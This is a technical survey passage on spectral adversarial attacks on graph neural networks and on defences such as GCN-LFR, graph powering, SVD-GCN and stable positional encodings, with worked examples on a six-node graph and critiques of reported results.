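Kenlay and colleagues tested the filter 1/(1 + λ) on random graphs with 100 nodes, changing 10% of the edges. A projected-gradient attack changed the output most. On graphs with a few highly connected hubs, it tended to target low-degree nodes, and on graphs where every node had degree 3, it tended to add edges next to one another. Both patterns fit the bound, but some of the experiments broke the condition on α, and the bound was generally poor on the graphs with hubs.

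The bound applies to a fixed filter, so it covers evasion but not the effect of poisoning on trained weights. It also uses the Laplacian without added self-edges, so it does not apply directly to a GCN.

### When low frequencies move less

Eigenvectors with small Laplacian eigenvalues make up the low-frequency part of the spectrum. Several defences assume that attacks mostly disturb the high-frequency part. Chang, Rong and colleagues, who also developed GF-Attack, concluded in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) that this assumption holds only under certain conditions.

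They work with the eigenvalues of D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2), where low frequencies are positive and high frequencies negative. They use the same first-order estimate as the earlier attacks, which for an added edge (i, j) is p - λq, with p = 2u_i u_j and q = u_i² + u_j². Now compare a low-frequency eigenvalue λ_b with a high-frequency one, λ_a. Writing m for p_a - λ_a q_a, the low one moves less if

(p_b - m)/q_b < λ_b < (p_b + m)/q_b

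Chang and colleagues call this range, cut off at 0 and 1, the robust interval. Their theorem requires each of the two eigenvectors to be nonzero on at least one endpoint of the edge. For several edge flips, they use the tightest limits across the flips and require the flips to be all additions or all removals.

They also assume that the eigenvectors form an orthonormal basis of non-negative vectors, which ensures that m is not negative. No graph with an edge satisfies this assumption. Two perpendicular non-negative vectors cannot both be nonzero at the same node, so each eigenvector would be nonzero at only one node, and the matrix would be diagonal. Replacing m with its absolute value removes the need for the assumption and makes the interval correct to first order.

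The interval depends on both the flip and the graph. For the six-node graph, the table shows the exact changes in two eigenvalues and the interval calculated from the eigenvectors of A u = λ D u. The low-frequency eigenvalue is 0.795, whose eigenvector separates the triangles, and the high-frequency eigenvalue is -0.629.

| Flip | 0.795 moves by | -0.629 moves by | Robust interval |
|---|---|---|---|
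| Remove 1-2 | 0.058 | 0.275 | 0.574 to 1 |
| Add 1-6 | 0.218 | 0.038 | empty |

When the attacker removes an edge inside a cluster, which does little harm, the low frequency moves less than the high one. When the attacker adds an edge between the two clusters, the low frequency moves nearly six times as far as the high one. A defence that relies on low frequencies is therefore weakest against the edge flips that most threaten a classifier on this graph.

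Chang and colleagues applied one-edge attacks to 40 target nodes on five datasets and checked the lowest-frequency quarter of the eigenvalues. Only about 40% of those eigenvalues fell inside the robust interval.

### Training on low frequencies

A defender cannot compute the interval without knowing the flip. GCN-LFR, the defence that Chang and colleagues propose, therefore tries to learn which low frequencies to trust. It trains the GCN alongside a second network that uses the same weights but replaces the graph filter with

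U_low F U_low^T

where U_low holds the lowest-frequency eigenvectors of the poisoned graph and F is a diagonal matrix of learned multipliers. Each round of training updates one network or the other, chosen at random. After training, the defender discards the second network and uses the GCN with its ordinary filter. Nothing in the method forces the entries of F into the robust interval, though Chang and colleagues found that more of them lay inside it after training.

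The table shows the accuracy of a GCN, in percent, under two poisoning attacks. Truncated SVD is the low-rank defence described below, and GNNGuard gives less weight to edges between nodes with dissimilar features.

| Attack and graph | No defence | Truncated SVD | GNNGuard | GCN-LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, one flip, Cora | 35.0 | 70.0 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| Nettack, one flip, CiteSeer | 42.5 | 82.5 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
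| Nettack, one flip, PubMed | 45.0 | 60.0 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Metattack, Cora | 70.1 | 71.7 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| Metattack, CiteSeer | 65.7 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| Metattack, PubMed | 80.7 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 85.5 |

GCN-LFR is the best defence in five of the six rows, usually by a small margin. On Cora under Nettack, it beats GNNGuard by only one of the 40 target nodes. Its benefit against Metattack is also uncertain, because another table in the paper shows a gain on Cora of 2.0 points (from 77.1% without a defence to 79.1%) instead of 7.6. That table also lists 94.3% for GCN-LFR on the attacked version of Amazon Photo, a network of products bought together. This is probably a misprint, since it is higher than the 92.8% for GCN-LFR on the clean graph and the paper gives 88.7% elsewhere.

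The defence can reduce accuracy when there is no attack. On a network of computer-science co-authors, it lowered the clean accuracy of JK-Net, a GCN variant that combines the outputs of several layers, from 92.7% to 89.1%.

Neither Nettack nor Metattack accounts for GCN-LFR when it chooses flips. An attacker who knew the defence could add the second network to the training that Metattack differentiates through, but the main experiments include no such attack. They also leave out GF-Attack, although the same group designed both GF-Attack and GCN-LFR.

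### Replacing the Laplacian with graph powers

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Power up! Robust Graph Convolutional Network via Graph Powering*, change the operator instead of selecting from its spectrum. They argue that in sparse graphs, a few high-degree nodes can produce large eigenvalues that hide the ones carrying the community structure. Raising the adjacency matrix to a power doesn't help, because its eigenvectors stay the same. Their alternative is

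θ_0 A^[0] + θ_1 A^[1] + ... + θ_r A^[r]

where A^[k] has a 1 for every pair of nodes whose shortest path has exactly k edges, and the weights θ_k can be learned.

The supporting theorem concerns a random graph with two equal communities, where an edge joins two nodes with probability a/n if they are in the same community and b/n otherwise. Let s = (a + b)/2 and t = (a - b)/2. The two leading eigenvalues are separated from the rest if t² > s, r grows as c log n with c log s < 1/4, and the weights for distances above r/2 do not vanish. Their eigenvectors then recover the communities as n goes to infinity. The theorem assumes that edges are placed independently at random, so it does not cover edges that an attacker places deliberately.

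Powering can also amplify a false edge. Connecting all pairs of nodes in the six-node graph that are at most two steps apart gives 11 edges. Adding the false edge 1-6 to the original graph raises the total to 14, because it also brings nodes 1 and 5, and nodes 2 and 6, within two steps of each other.

Jin and colleagues use the idea in two ways. The first, r-GCN, trains an ordinary GCN on the original graph and a powered graph together. The second, VPN, puts the new operator inside the GCN and prunes connections between nodes with dissimilar features. Accuracy on clean graphs rose slightly:

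| Model | CiteSeer | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.3 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| r-GCN | 71.3 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| VPN | 71.4 | 81.9 | 79.6 |

Even these gains may be overstated, because the figures for the new models average the 50 of 100 runs with the highest validation accuracy, while the GCN figures match those Kipf and Welling published.

The only attack tested was DICE, used for evasion. Both models were generally more robust than a GCN, by a margin that grew with the number of flips, although the benefit was smaller on PubMed. DICE does not take the defence into account, so these tests give little evidence of robustness to an attacker who does.

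### Low-rank reconstruction

SVD-GCN, also called GCN-SVD, replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation before the GCN uses it. The approximation keeps only the components of the matrix's singular value decomposition with the largest singular values, usually the top 50. Entezari and colleagues proposed it in 2020 after observing that Nettack's flips mostly affect the small singular values.

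However, a low-rank approximation can include high-frequency components. Because A is symmetric, truncation keeps the eigenvalues with the largest absolute values, including strongly negative ones at the high-frequency end. In the six-node graph, A has the eigenvalues 2.414, 1.732, -0.414, -1, -1 and -1.732. After 2.414, a rank-2 approximation has room for only one of 1.732, which separates the triangles, and -1.732, which belongs to the most rapidly alternating pattern. Either could be kept, because their singular values are equal.

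Entezari and colleagues tested SVD-GCN against an attacker who knew about it. Their attack took Nettack's flips, replaced the leading singular components of that change with those of the clean graph, and added the result to A. This harmed the model, but the attacker could make small changes to every entry of A, which real edge flips cannot do.

A better-designed attack did far more damage with real flips. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues first had to deal with the gradient of the truncated SVD, which is too unstable to guide an attack. They approximated the effect of a change ΔA by

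truncated(A + ΔA) ≈ truncated(A) + W ∘ ΔA

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The weight W_ij estimates how much of a flip survives truncation. If P is the projection onto the retained eigenvectors, W_ij = (P_ii + P_jj)/2. For a rank-3 approximation of the six-node graph, P_ii is 0.75 at nodes 3 and 4 and 0.375 at the others. A flip of 3-4 therefore has twice the weight of a flip of 1-6.

The attacks on SVD-GCN mostly connected high-degree nodes, which dominate the leading eigenvectors of A. Under the bound of Kenlay and colleagues, edge flips are safest at high-degree nodes, but that bound applies to the normalised Laplacian. SVD-GCN truncates A before normalising it, which makes these nodes a weakness.

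In tests on the whole Cora ML graph, the attacks reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% with poisoning of 2.5% of the edges and to 9% with evasion at 5%. Guessing uniformly among the seven classes would give 14%.

### What happened to other defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues catalogued 49 defences and attacked seven, including GNNGuard and SVD-GCN. They chose the seven before running any experiments and usually picked the most cited defence in each category. They retuned most of the defences to make them as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy.

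Each model's robustness score combined its accuracy over a range of attack budgets. Attacks adapted to the defence lowered this score by 40% on average compared with attacks prepared for an undefended GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN in the tests on whole graphs. Two, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, kept some advantage in certain settings, but less than their designers had reported.

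ProGNN, another of the seven, learns a cleaned-up graph while penalising high rank. This penalty made gradients difficult to compute, so the attackers left it out of the gradient calculation and restored it for the final test. They also found that flips often worked only if ProGNN trained from the same random starting weights, and solved this by attacking several trained copies at once.

GCN-LFR and graph powering are in the catalogue but, unlike the seven defences, have not been tested against an attacker who knows how they work. The results for those seven give little reason to assume that either would resist such an attacker.

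The changes in the spectrum also undermine the original argument for low-rank defences. Compared with attacks on an ordinary GCN, the attacks on SVD-GCN disturbed the large singular values more and the small ones less. Even against the ordinary GCN, some effective attacks changed mainly the large singular values. The high-frequency pattern seen with Nettack therefore does not hold for harmful flips in general.

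Testing a new defence on graphs made to attack other models is a useful first check, and Mujkanovic and colleagues published their attacked graphs for this purpose. But SVD-GCN would partly pass this check if the collection left out the graphs made to attack it.

### Spectral change as a training signal

The same calculations can help train a model. In contrastive learning on graphs, a model receives two altered copies of a graph and learns, without labels, to give each node similar vectors in both. Many methods alter the graph by dropping random edges, whereas *Spectral Augmentation for Self-Supervised Learning on Graphs* picks alterations that change the spectrum most. *Rethinking Spectral Augmentation for Contrast-based Graph Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) describes the aim as making the model rely on stable parts of the spectrum and ignore edges whose removal or addition would change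 the spectrum drastically. *Spectral-Aware Augmentation for Enhanced Graph Representation Learning* (2023) argues that using the same alterations on every type of graph gives poorer results.

*Self-Supervised Graph Learning via Spectral Bootstrapping and Laplacian-Based Augmentations* (Bini and Marchand-Maillet, 2025) combines this approach with adversarial training in a method called LaplaceGNN. The method creates one view of the graph by maximising the norm of the normalised Laplacian's spectrum and another by minimising it, and favours changes at central nodes. A teacher network processes the first view and a student network processes the second. During training, small worst-case changes to the teacher's internal features make it harder for the two networks to agree.

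The minimising view is meant to preserve the original structure, but a spectrum with a small norm may be far from the original spectrum. The printed formula also multiplies the Laplacian by another matrix. The product is generally not symmetric, and a matrix that is not symmetric cannot be the Laplacian of an undirected graph.

The robustness tests on Cora include a spectral attack. With flips equal to 20% of the edges, LaplaceGNN had the following accuracy:

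| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 88.44 |
| Random | 88.23 |
| DICE | 87.01 |
| GF-Attack | 87.00 |
| Metattack | 74.07 |

An ordinary GCN scored 31.04% under the same Metattack budget, and the best competing method was 4.15 points behind LaplaceGNN. The small loss under GF-Attack is less impressive, because that attack rarely did better than random flips when Xu and colleagues used it on a whole graph in the STACK paper. None of the four attacks was adapted to LaplaceGNN. The comparison also doesn't show whether the protection comes from the spectral views or the adversarial training.

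### Finding fragile nodes

Spectral scores can also show a defender which nodes need protection. Wang (2024), in *Improving Graph Neural Network Training, Defense and Hypergraph Partitioning*, uses a measure called Spade, which compares the graph that enters a model with the one implied by its output. Let L_X be the Laplacian of the input graph. For the output, join each node to the nodes with the most similar vectors in the model's hidden layer, and call the Laplacian of that graph L_Y. The largest eigenvalues ζ of

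L_X v = ζ L_Y v

belong to patterns that vary strongly between neighbours in the input but little between neighbours in the output. An edge (p, q) gets the score

sum over the leading eigenvectors of ζ_k (v_kp - v_kq)²

A high edge score means the model places two connected nodes far apart, and a node's score is the average over its edges. The formula resembles the first-order estimate for an edge flip, (u_i - u_j)², but also accounts for what the trained model does with the graph.

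Wang's defence trains a GNN on the robust nodes, those with low scores, and gives each fragile node the label of the robust node it is most closely connected to. The test used 200 nodes on Cora and an attack that deletes a target's edges one at a time, each time choosing the deletion that most lowers the score of the correct class. The defence raised accuracy after the attack from 73.0% to 76.5% for a GCN, a gain of seven nodes, and from 74.5% to 79.0% for a graph attention network, a gain of nine. The attacker could not add edges, and Wang does not explain how the attack handles fragile nodes, which receive a copied label and have no class scores of their own.

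Wang also trained models on only the most fragile 80% of the training nodes. After five passes through the data, a GCN on PubMed reached 80.8% accuracy, compared with 66.7% when trained on all the training nodes. Five passes is a very short training run, so this result mainly reflects how quickly the model learns at the start.

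## Attacks on eigenvectors, on edge weights and by added nodes

Lin and colleagues left control of the eigenvectors to future work. Eigenvectors matter most for graph transformers, some of which take them directly as input. In a graph transformer, every node can use information from every other node, weighted by learned attention scores. The attention itself ignores the edges, so the model needs positional encodings that describe where each node is in the graph.

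*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first attacks adapted to graph transformers. Two of the five models it attacks use Laplacian eigenvectors. In these experiments, SAN (Spectral Attention Network) takes the 10 to 24 smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian and each node's entries in the matching eigenvectors. A small transformer turns these into the node's encoding. GPS (short for "general, powerful, scalable") feeds the same kind of input to a simpler encoder and combines attention with message passing, in which nodes average over their neighbours as in a GCN. Of the other three, Graphormer uses node degrees and shortest-path distances, GRIT uses random-walk probabilities, and Polynormer has no positional encodings.

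### Why the gradient breaks down

The attacker in this study knows the trained model and changes the graph at test time. The attacker searches for these changes with PRBCD, which needs the gradient of the task loss with respect to each edge. For SAN and GPS, that gradient has to pass through the eigenvectors, which presents three obstacles.

First, if u is an eigenvector, so is -u, and a solver may return either. In the six-node graph, the entry for node 1 in the second eigenvector of L is 0.465 or -0.465. A tiny change to an edge could make the solver switch signs, and that entry in the model's input would change by 0.93.

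Repeated eigenvalues cause a similar jump. Foth and colleagues give the example of the 2 × 2 identity matrix, for which (1, 1)/√2 and (1, -1)/√2 are valid eigenvectors. Adding any nonzero ε to one diagonal entry, however small, leaves only (1, 0) and (0, 1) as eigenvectors, up to sign, a turn of 45 degrees from the first pair.

Finally, when two eigenvalues are close but unequal, the derivative exists but contains 1 divided by their difference, so it can be enormous.

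SPAC avoids the sign problem because the derivative of an eigenvalue contains its eigenvector twice, which cancels the sign.

### First-order estimates inside the attack

Foth and colleagues replace the eigen-decomposition with first-order estimates of the eigenvalues and eigenvectors. These estimates are simple functions of the change in the Laplacian, so the attack can differentiate them. They start from the clean graph's eigenvectors, and the eigenvectors' signs stay fixed.

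For a repeated eigenvalue, the attack first picks a suitable basis with degenerate perturbation theory. It puts the solver's eigenvectors for that eigenvalue in the columns of a matrix Q, then combines those columns using the eigenvectors of the small matrix Q^T ΔL Q. In the identity example, this selects (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the start, so the jump disappears. The right basis depends on ΔL, so the method guarantees continuity only along a straight line from the clean graph to one particular changed graph. The basis may still jump when the search moves towards a different set of edges.

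The noise that Lin and colleagues add to the adjacency matrix usually separates repeated eigenvalues, but it is not guaranteed to, and it also disturbs the eigenvectors. Foth and colleagues propose a more controlled version as an alternative to the first-order estimates. They shift the eigenvalues by the smallest amounts that keep neighbouring eigenvalues at least 0.0001 apart, leave the eigenvectors unchanged, and then differentiate through the eigen-decomposition as usual. On the six-node graph, the two normalised eigenvalues at 1.5 would become 1.49995 and 1.50005.

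Neither method removes the third obstacle, because the first-order formula still divides by the gap between unequal eigenvalues. With a minimum gap of 0.0001, this division can multiply a term by as much as 10,000.

The estimates also conflict with one of the study's design principles, that the differentiable model should match the real one on every graph whose edge weights are all 0 or 1. The two models match exactly only on the clean graph. For example, after the attacker adds edge 1-6 to the six-node graph, the second normalised eigenvalue is 0.423, but the differentiable model would receive 0.452.

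Foth and colleagues say that repeated eigenvalues are rare in practice, but that seems doubtful for their own data, which include trees of retweets. If m users retweet the same post and nobody retweets them, the normalised Laplacian has the eigenvalue 1 at least m - 1 times. For example, a star with five nodes has the spectrum 0, 1, 1, 1, 2.

The attack must also relax SAN's attention, which uses separate weights for connected and unconnected pairs of nodes. When an edge is present with probability p during the search, the attack multiplies that pair's contribution to the attention for connected pairs by p and its contribution to the attention for unconnected pairs by 1 - p.

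### Experiments on graph transformers

The experiments use four datasets of small graphs:

- CLUSTER contains artificial graphs with about 117 nodes in six clusters. One node per cluster carries a label, and the model has to assign all the others.
- Reddit Threads contains graphs of about 24 users who reply to one another. The task is to tell discussions from other threads.
- Politifact and gossipcop contain retweet trees for political and celebrity news, and the task is to detect fake stories.

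On the news datasets, the attacker adds nodes instead of flipping edges. Each added node is a real user from another tree, with its original features, and the result must still be a valid retweet tree. Every attack runs for 125 steps, samples 20 sets of actual changes from the resulting probabilities and keeps the strongest set. Foth and colleagues attacked the first 50 test graphs in each dataset with four random seeds.

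The table gives accuracy in percent for the three models with published figures at fixed budgets. Each cell lists accuracy on clean data, under random changes, and under the strongest variant of the adaptive attack.

| Dataset and budget | Graphormer | SAN | GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUSTER, 1% | 77.9 / 66.5 / 46.8 | 76.1 / 65.7 / 53.9 | 79.0 / 69.1 / 44.1 |
| CLUSTER, 1%, labelled nodes protected | 77.9 / 70.3 / 60.0 | 76.1 / 68.9 / 62.9 | 79.0 / 72.3 / 65.3 |
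| Politifact, 10% | 92.0 / 85.0 / 66.5 | 86.0 / 86.0 / 77.0 | 98.0 / 76.0 / 34.5 |
| Gossipcop, 10% | 98.0 / 61.5 / 38.0 | 98.0 / 87.5 / 89.5 | 84.0 / 82.0 / 73.5 |

GRIT's last two rows look swapped, because the other models score 98% on gossipcop and much less on politifact.

On CLUSTER, a 1% budget allows about 20 flips. Most of the adaptive attack's flips touch one of the six labelled nodes, which explains why even random changes do a lot of damage and why protecting those nodes helps. At small budgets, all the transformers were more accurate under attack than the message-passing networks, though their clean accuracy was also higher.

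The robustness ranking changed on the news datasets, where a GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers. SAN was an exception among the transformers and was surprisingly robust on both datasets. On gossipcop, random changes lowered its accuracy slightly more than the adaptive attack did, but the difference was only one graph out of 50. The eigenvectors don't explain SAN's robustness, since GPS uses them too and was not unusually robust.

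On Reddit Threads, the adaptive attack clearly beat the alternatives on Graphormer, GRIT and GPS. Foth and colleagues could not train a comparable Polynormer on this dataset. Against SAN, edge flips computed for a GCN did more damage than the attack designed for SAN. The suggested reasons are that the first-order estimates add noise to the gradient or make the search harder. The estimates are probably poor here, because they start from the clean graph even though the largest budget lets the attacker change 80% of the edges. But GPS relies on the same estimates, and the adaptive attack still worked best against it. Another possible reason is that the tuned SAN gives unconnected nodes only about 0.005% of its attention on this dataset, so it works much like a message-passing network and flips chosen for a GCN may transfer to it more easily.

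Transferred attacks were also useful on gossipcop, where changes computed for one transformer generally degraded another's performance more than changes computed for a GCN did. In some cases the best transferred attack beat the adaptive attack. Foth and colleagues recommend transferred attacks as a first test for a new model, before anyone designs an attack for it.

### How much the eigenvectors contribute

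Foth and colleagues also switched individual parts of the gradient on and off. The table shows SAN's accuracy on CLUSTER with a 1% budget.

| Gradient passes through | All edges allowed | Labelled nodes protected |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and first-order estimates | 54.0 | 63.3 |
| Attention and separated eigenvalues | 54.4 | 62.9 |
| Attention only | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| First-order estimates only | 57.1 | 67.2 |
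| Separated eigenvalues only | 55.1 | 67.3 |
| Nothing (random changes) | 65.7 | 68.9 |

The attack does just as well without any gradient through the eigenvectors. When the labelled nodes are protected, an attack using only the eigenvector gradient does less than two points better than random changes. The two ways of handling repeated eigenvalues perform about equally.

On the news datasets, the attack also estimates the probability that each candidate node is connected to the tree, and weights the node's influence by that probability. Using only the gradient through this probability left SAN with 77.0% accuracy on politifact. Adding the attention and first-order gradients weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 83.5%.

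These results concern how the attacker finds the changes. Changing the edges still changes the encodings, so the altered eigenvectors may well reduce SAN's accuracy even when the search doesn't use them. Separating the effect of the encodings from that of the attention would require testing SAN with clean encodings and attacked attention, or the reverse.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a model on attacked graphs. Foth and colleagues adapted "free" adversarial training, which goes through the same small batch of graphs several times and updates both the attack and the model's weights on each pass. This made Graphormer, one of the least robust models, substantially more robust on both news datasets, but helped a GCN little. They attribute the difference to attention, which can learn to disregard suspicious nodes, whereas a GCN's filter is fixed.

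The training needs at least twice as many model evaluations as normal training, multiplied by the number of graphs in a batch, and has to recompute the positional encodings for every attacked graph. Foth and colleagues did not train SAN or GPS this way, so it is unknown whether models that use Laplacian eigenvectors would benefit as much as Graphormer.

### Stable positional encodings

Another approach is to design encodings that cannot change abruptly when the Laplacian changes slightly. Earlier models handled the sign problem by flipping signs at random during training or by using networks whose output does not depend on the sign. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Stability of Expressive Positional Encodings for Graphs* that this is not enough, because a small change to the Laplacian can still produce completely different eigenvectors. Networks that handle repeated eigenvalues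 correctly have the same weakness, because they process each eigenspace separately and their output can jump when one eigenspace splits into two.

The proposed encoding, SPE (stable and expressive positional encodings), computes matrices of the form

V diag(φ(λ)) V^T

where V holds the d lowest eigenvectors, λ the corresponding eigenvalues, and φ is a learned continuous function that assigns a weight to each eigenvector. A second network turns several such matrices into one vector per node. Each eigenvector appears twice in the product, so its sign cancels. Eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues get equal weights, and the result does not depend on the choice of basis. As two eigenvalues approach each other, so do their weights. In the identity example, the matrix changes from φ(1) on both diagonal entries to φ(1) and φ(1 + ε), which is a small change, although the eigenvectors turn by 45 degrees.

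Huang and colleagues prove that if x is the Frobenius norm of the change in the normalised Laplacian, after matching the nodes of the two graphs as well as possible, the encoding changes by at most

(α_1 + α_2) d^(5/4) √x + (α_2 d/γ + α_3) x

The α's depend on the two networks, and γ is the gap between the last eigenvalue used and the first one left out. Gaps among the eigenvalues used do not affect the bound. On the six-node graph, γ is 0.962 for d = 2. For d = 4, the cut falls between the two eigenvalues equal to 1.5, so γ is zero and the bound is infinite.

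The theorem gives almost no protection against an edge flip, though. If B is the second network's sensitivity times the sum of the largest norms the φ functions can produce, then the encodings of any two graphs differ by at most 2B, and α_2 is 5.7B. With d = 10, the first term alone exceeds 2B once x is above 0.0004. A flip changes two entries of the normalised Laplacian by about 1/√(d_i d_j), so x stays below 0.0004 only if the two nodes have degrees in the thousands.

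SPE may still be more robust in practice than the bound implies. Huang and colleagues tested it on predicting the properties of molecules, including kinds of molecules that differed from the training data, and it clearly outperformed less stable encodings. They also found that greater stability makes the encoding less expressive. None of these tests involved an attacker, and the SAN and GPS models that Foth and colleagues attacked did not use SPE. No later attack on SPE appears to have been published. Such an attack might be easier to build than one on SAN, because an encoding that varies smoothly with the edges gives the attacker a more reliable gradient.

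### Changing edge weights

Wang's (2025) *SEA* (spectral edge attack) keeps every edge and changes only the weights. It ranks edges by the Spade score from Wang's defence for fragile nodes. The score is high when the model places two connected nodes far apart. To compute it, SEA uses the 20 leading eigenvectors and a nearest-neighbour graph of the model's internal representations, with 50 neighbours per node. SEA then raises the weight of the top 10% of edges from 1 to 2.

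An edge with a high score probably joins nodes of different classes, and a larger weight makes the model mix those nodes more. On the six-node graph, the linear classifier from the comparison with gradient-based attacks has an average margin of 0.720. Doubling the weight of the bridge, 3-4, lowers the margin to 0.604, while doubling the weight of any other edge raises it slightly, to about 0.73. Adding the false edge 1-6 lowers the margin more than doubling the bridge's weight does.

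In the third version of the paper, from December 20, 2025, Wang tested the attack on Cora with three models. The table shows the clean accuracy and the drops in percentage points. The figures for random reweighting are averages over ten trials.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop under SEA | Drop under random reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 89.54 | 1.23 | -0.25 |
| Graph attention network | 88.44 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
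| GraphSAGE | 89.17 | 0.62 | 0.23 |

GraphSAGE, another message-passing network, here takes a weighted average over each node's neighbours. SEA does better than random reweighting in every row of the table, so the score carries information about which edges matter. But the damage is small for a budget of 543 edges. SPAC raised a GCN's error on Cora by 3.6 points with half that share of the edges, though in a different set-up. Wang does not compare SEA with any other attack, and the table has no error bars.

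The comparison of Laplacians assumes that any two nodes connected in the input graph are also connected, perhaps indirectly, in the nearest-neighbour graph. This may fail because a good classifier pulls the classes apart. If a model separates the two triangles so well that the nearest-neighbour graph has no link between them, the pattern that distinguishes the triangles drops out of the calculation. The bridge still gets the highest score of the seven edges if the attacker uses only the leading eigenvector, but it gets the lowest if the attacker uses all four remaining eigenvectors.

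Wang argues that SEA is harder to detect than other attacks because the pattern of connections stays the same, but the experiment doesn't support this. Every edge in Cora has weight 1, so a defender can find all 543 attacked edges by looking for any other weight, and can undo the attack by resetting them. The change isn't small in spectral terms either. Raising a weight from 1 to 2 changes the graph Laplacian by b b^T, exactly as much as adding a new edge. The argument is more plausible for graphs whose weights already vary, such as records of how often people call each other, but Wang did not test such a graph or run any detection method.

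### Adding nodes

An attacker who cannot change other people's links may still be able to open new accounts. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) extend spectral distance to this case in *Spectral adversarial attack on graph via node injection*. Their poisoning attack, SpNIA, uses gradients to add nodes that maximize this distance. The new nodes may also connect to one another. Ou and colleagues report that SpNIA significantly reduces the performance of graph neural networks on benchmark datasets.

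The larger graph has more eigenvalues than the original, and SpNIA uses an optimisation framework built to handle this mismatch. How an attack pairs the eigenvalues can determine which nodes it adds. The attack can treat each new node as already present but isolated, which adds a zero to the original spectrum of L. It can also compare the original eigenvalues with only the same number of the larger graph's lowest eigenvalues. The table shows both methods for the six-node graph when the attacker adds a seventh node with two edges.

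| New node joined to | Distance with a zero added | Distance over the six lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 (one in each triangle) | 2.06 | 1.56 |
| 1 and 2 (same triangle) | 2.21 | 1.09 |

The first method favours the node that joins a single triangle, which does little to blur the clusters, while the second favours the node that links the two triangles. For the normalised Laplacian, an isolated node can contribute either 0 or 1, depending on how the software avoids dividing by zero.

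Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, combine added nodes with chosen edge weights. Their attack, PEA, also follows an eigenvector, but one computed from the model's output instead of the Laplacian. It works at test time, with one query and no gradients. The derivation starts from a two-layer SGC with output S²XΘ, where S is the normalised adjacency matrix. If S_v holds the weights between old and new nodes, and the new nodes have no features, the output for the old nodes changes by

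S_v S_v^T X Θ

For a fixed total weight, this change is largest when the weights are proportional to the top eigenvector of HH^T, with H = XΘ. An attacker who does not know Θ uses the model's output Z in place of H. Kohli and Sikdar justify the substitution with a chain of inequalities, but in the last step they treat an upper bound on the damage as the damage itself. The case for using Z therefore depends on their experiments, in which PEA consistently lowered performance on several tasks.

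PEA's objective, like those of STACK and SPAC, does not distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones. In the six-node graph, let H be 1 on the first triangle and -1 on the second, as in the earlier classifier. The added node that maximizes the objective then has positive weights to one triangle and negative weights to the other, and the output changes by a positive multiple of H. Every node's margin increases, so the attack makes correct predictions more confident. The objective fits better for tasks that predict a number, such as a property of a molecule, because any large change is likely to be an error.

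Adding nodes is often more realistic than editing existing links, as Kohli and Sikdar argue, but that does not make the new nodes hard to find. PEA's new nodes have no features by default, and Kohli and Sikdar report that filtering the input can substantially reduce the worst effects. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, found that defences can easily tell injected nodes from normal ones. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Aware Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Imperceptible Node Injection*, attribute this to the large number of nodes that many attacks add. The links among SpNIA's new nodes could also expose them, if the nodes form a dense group with few ties to the rest of the graph.

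To check how visible their added nodes were, Foth and colleagues measured how similar each node's features were to those of its neighbours. No attacked test graph had lower values than the training graphs already contained, so a defence that removes unusually dissimilar nodes would miss the added ones. This result comes from a single measure and depends on the attacker having access to real users' features. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and Zuo, 2025) describes a trade-off for attackers who have to invent features, which is that injection attacks designed to get past defences often do less damage to undefended models.
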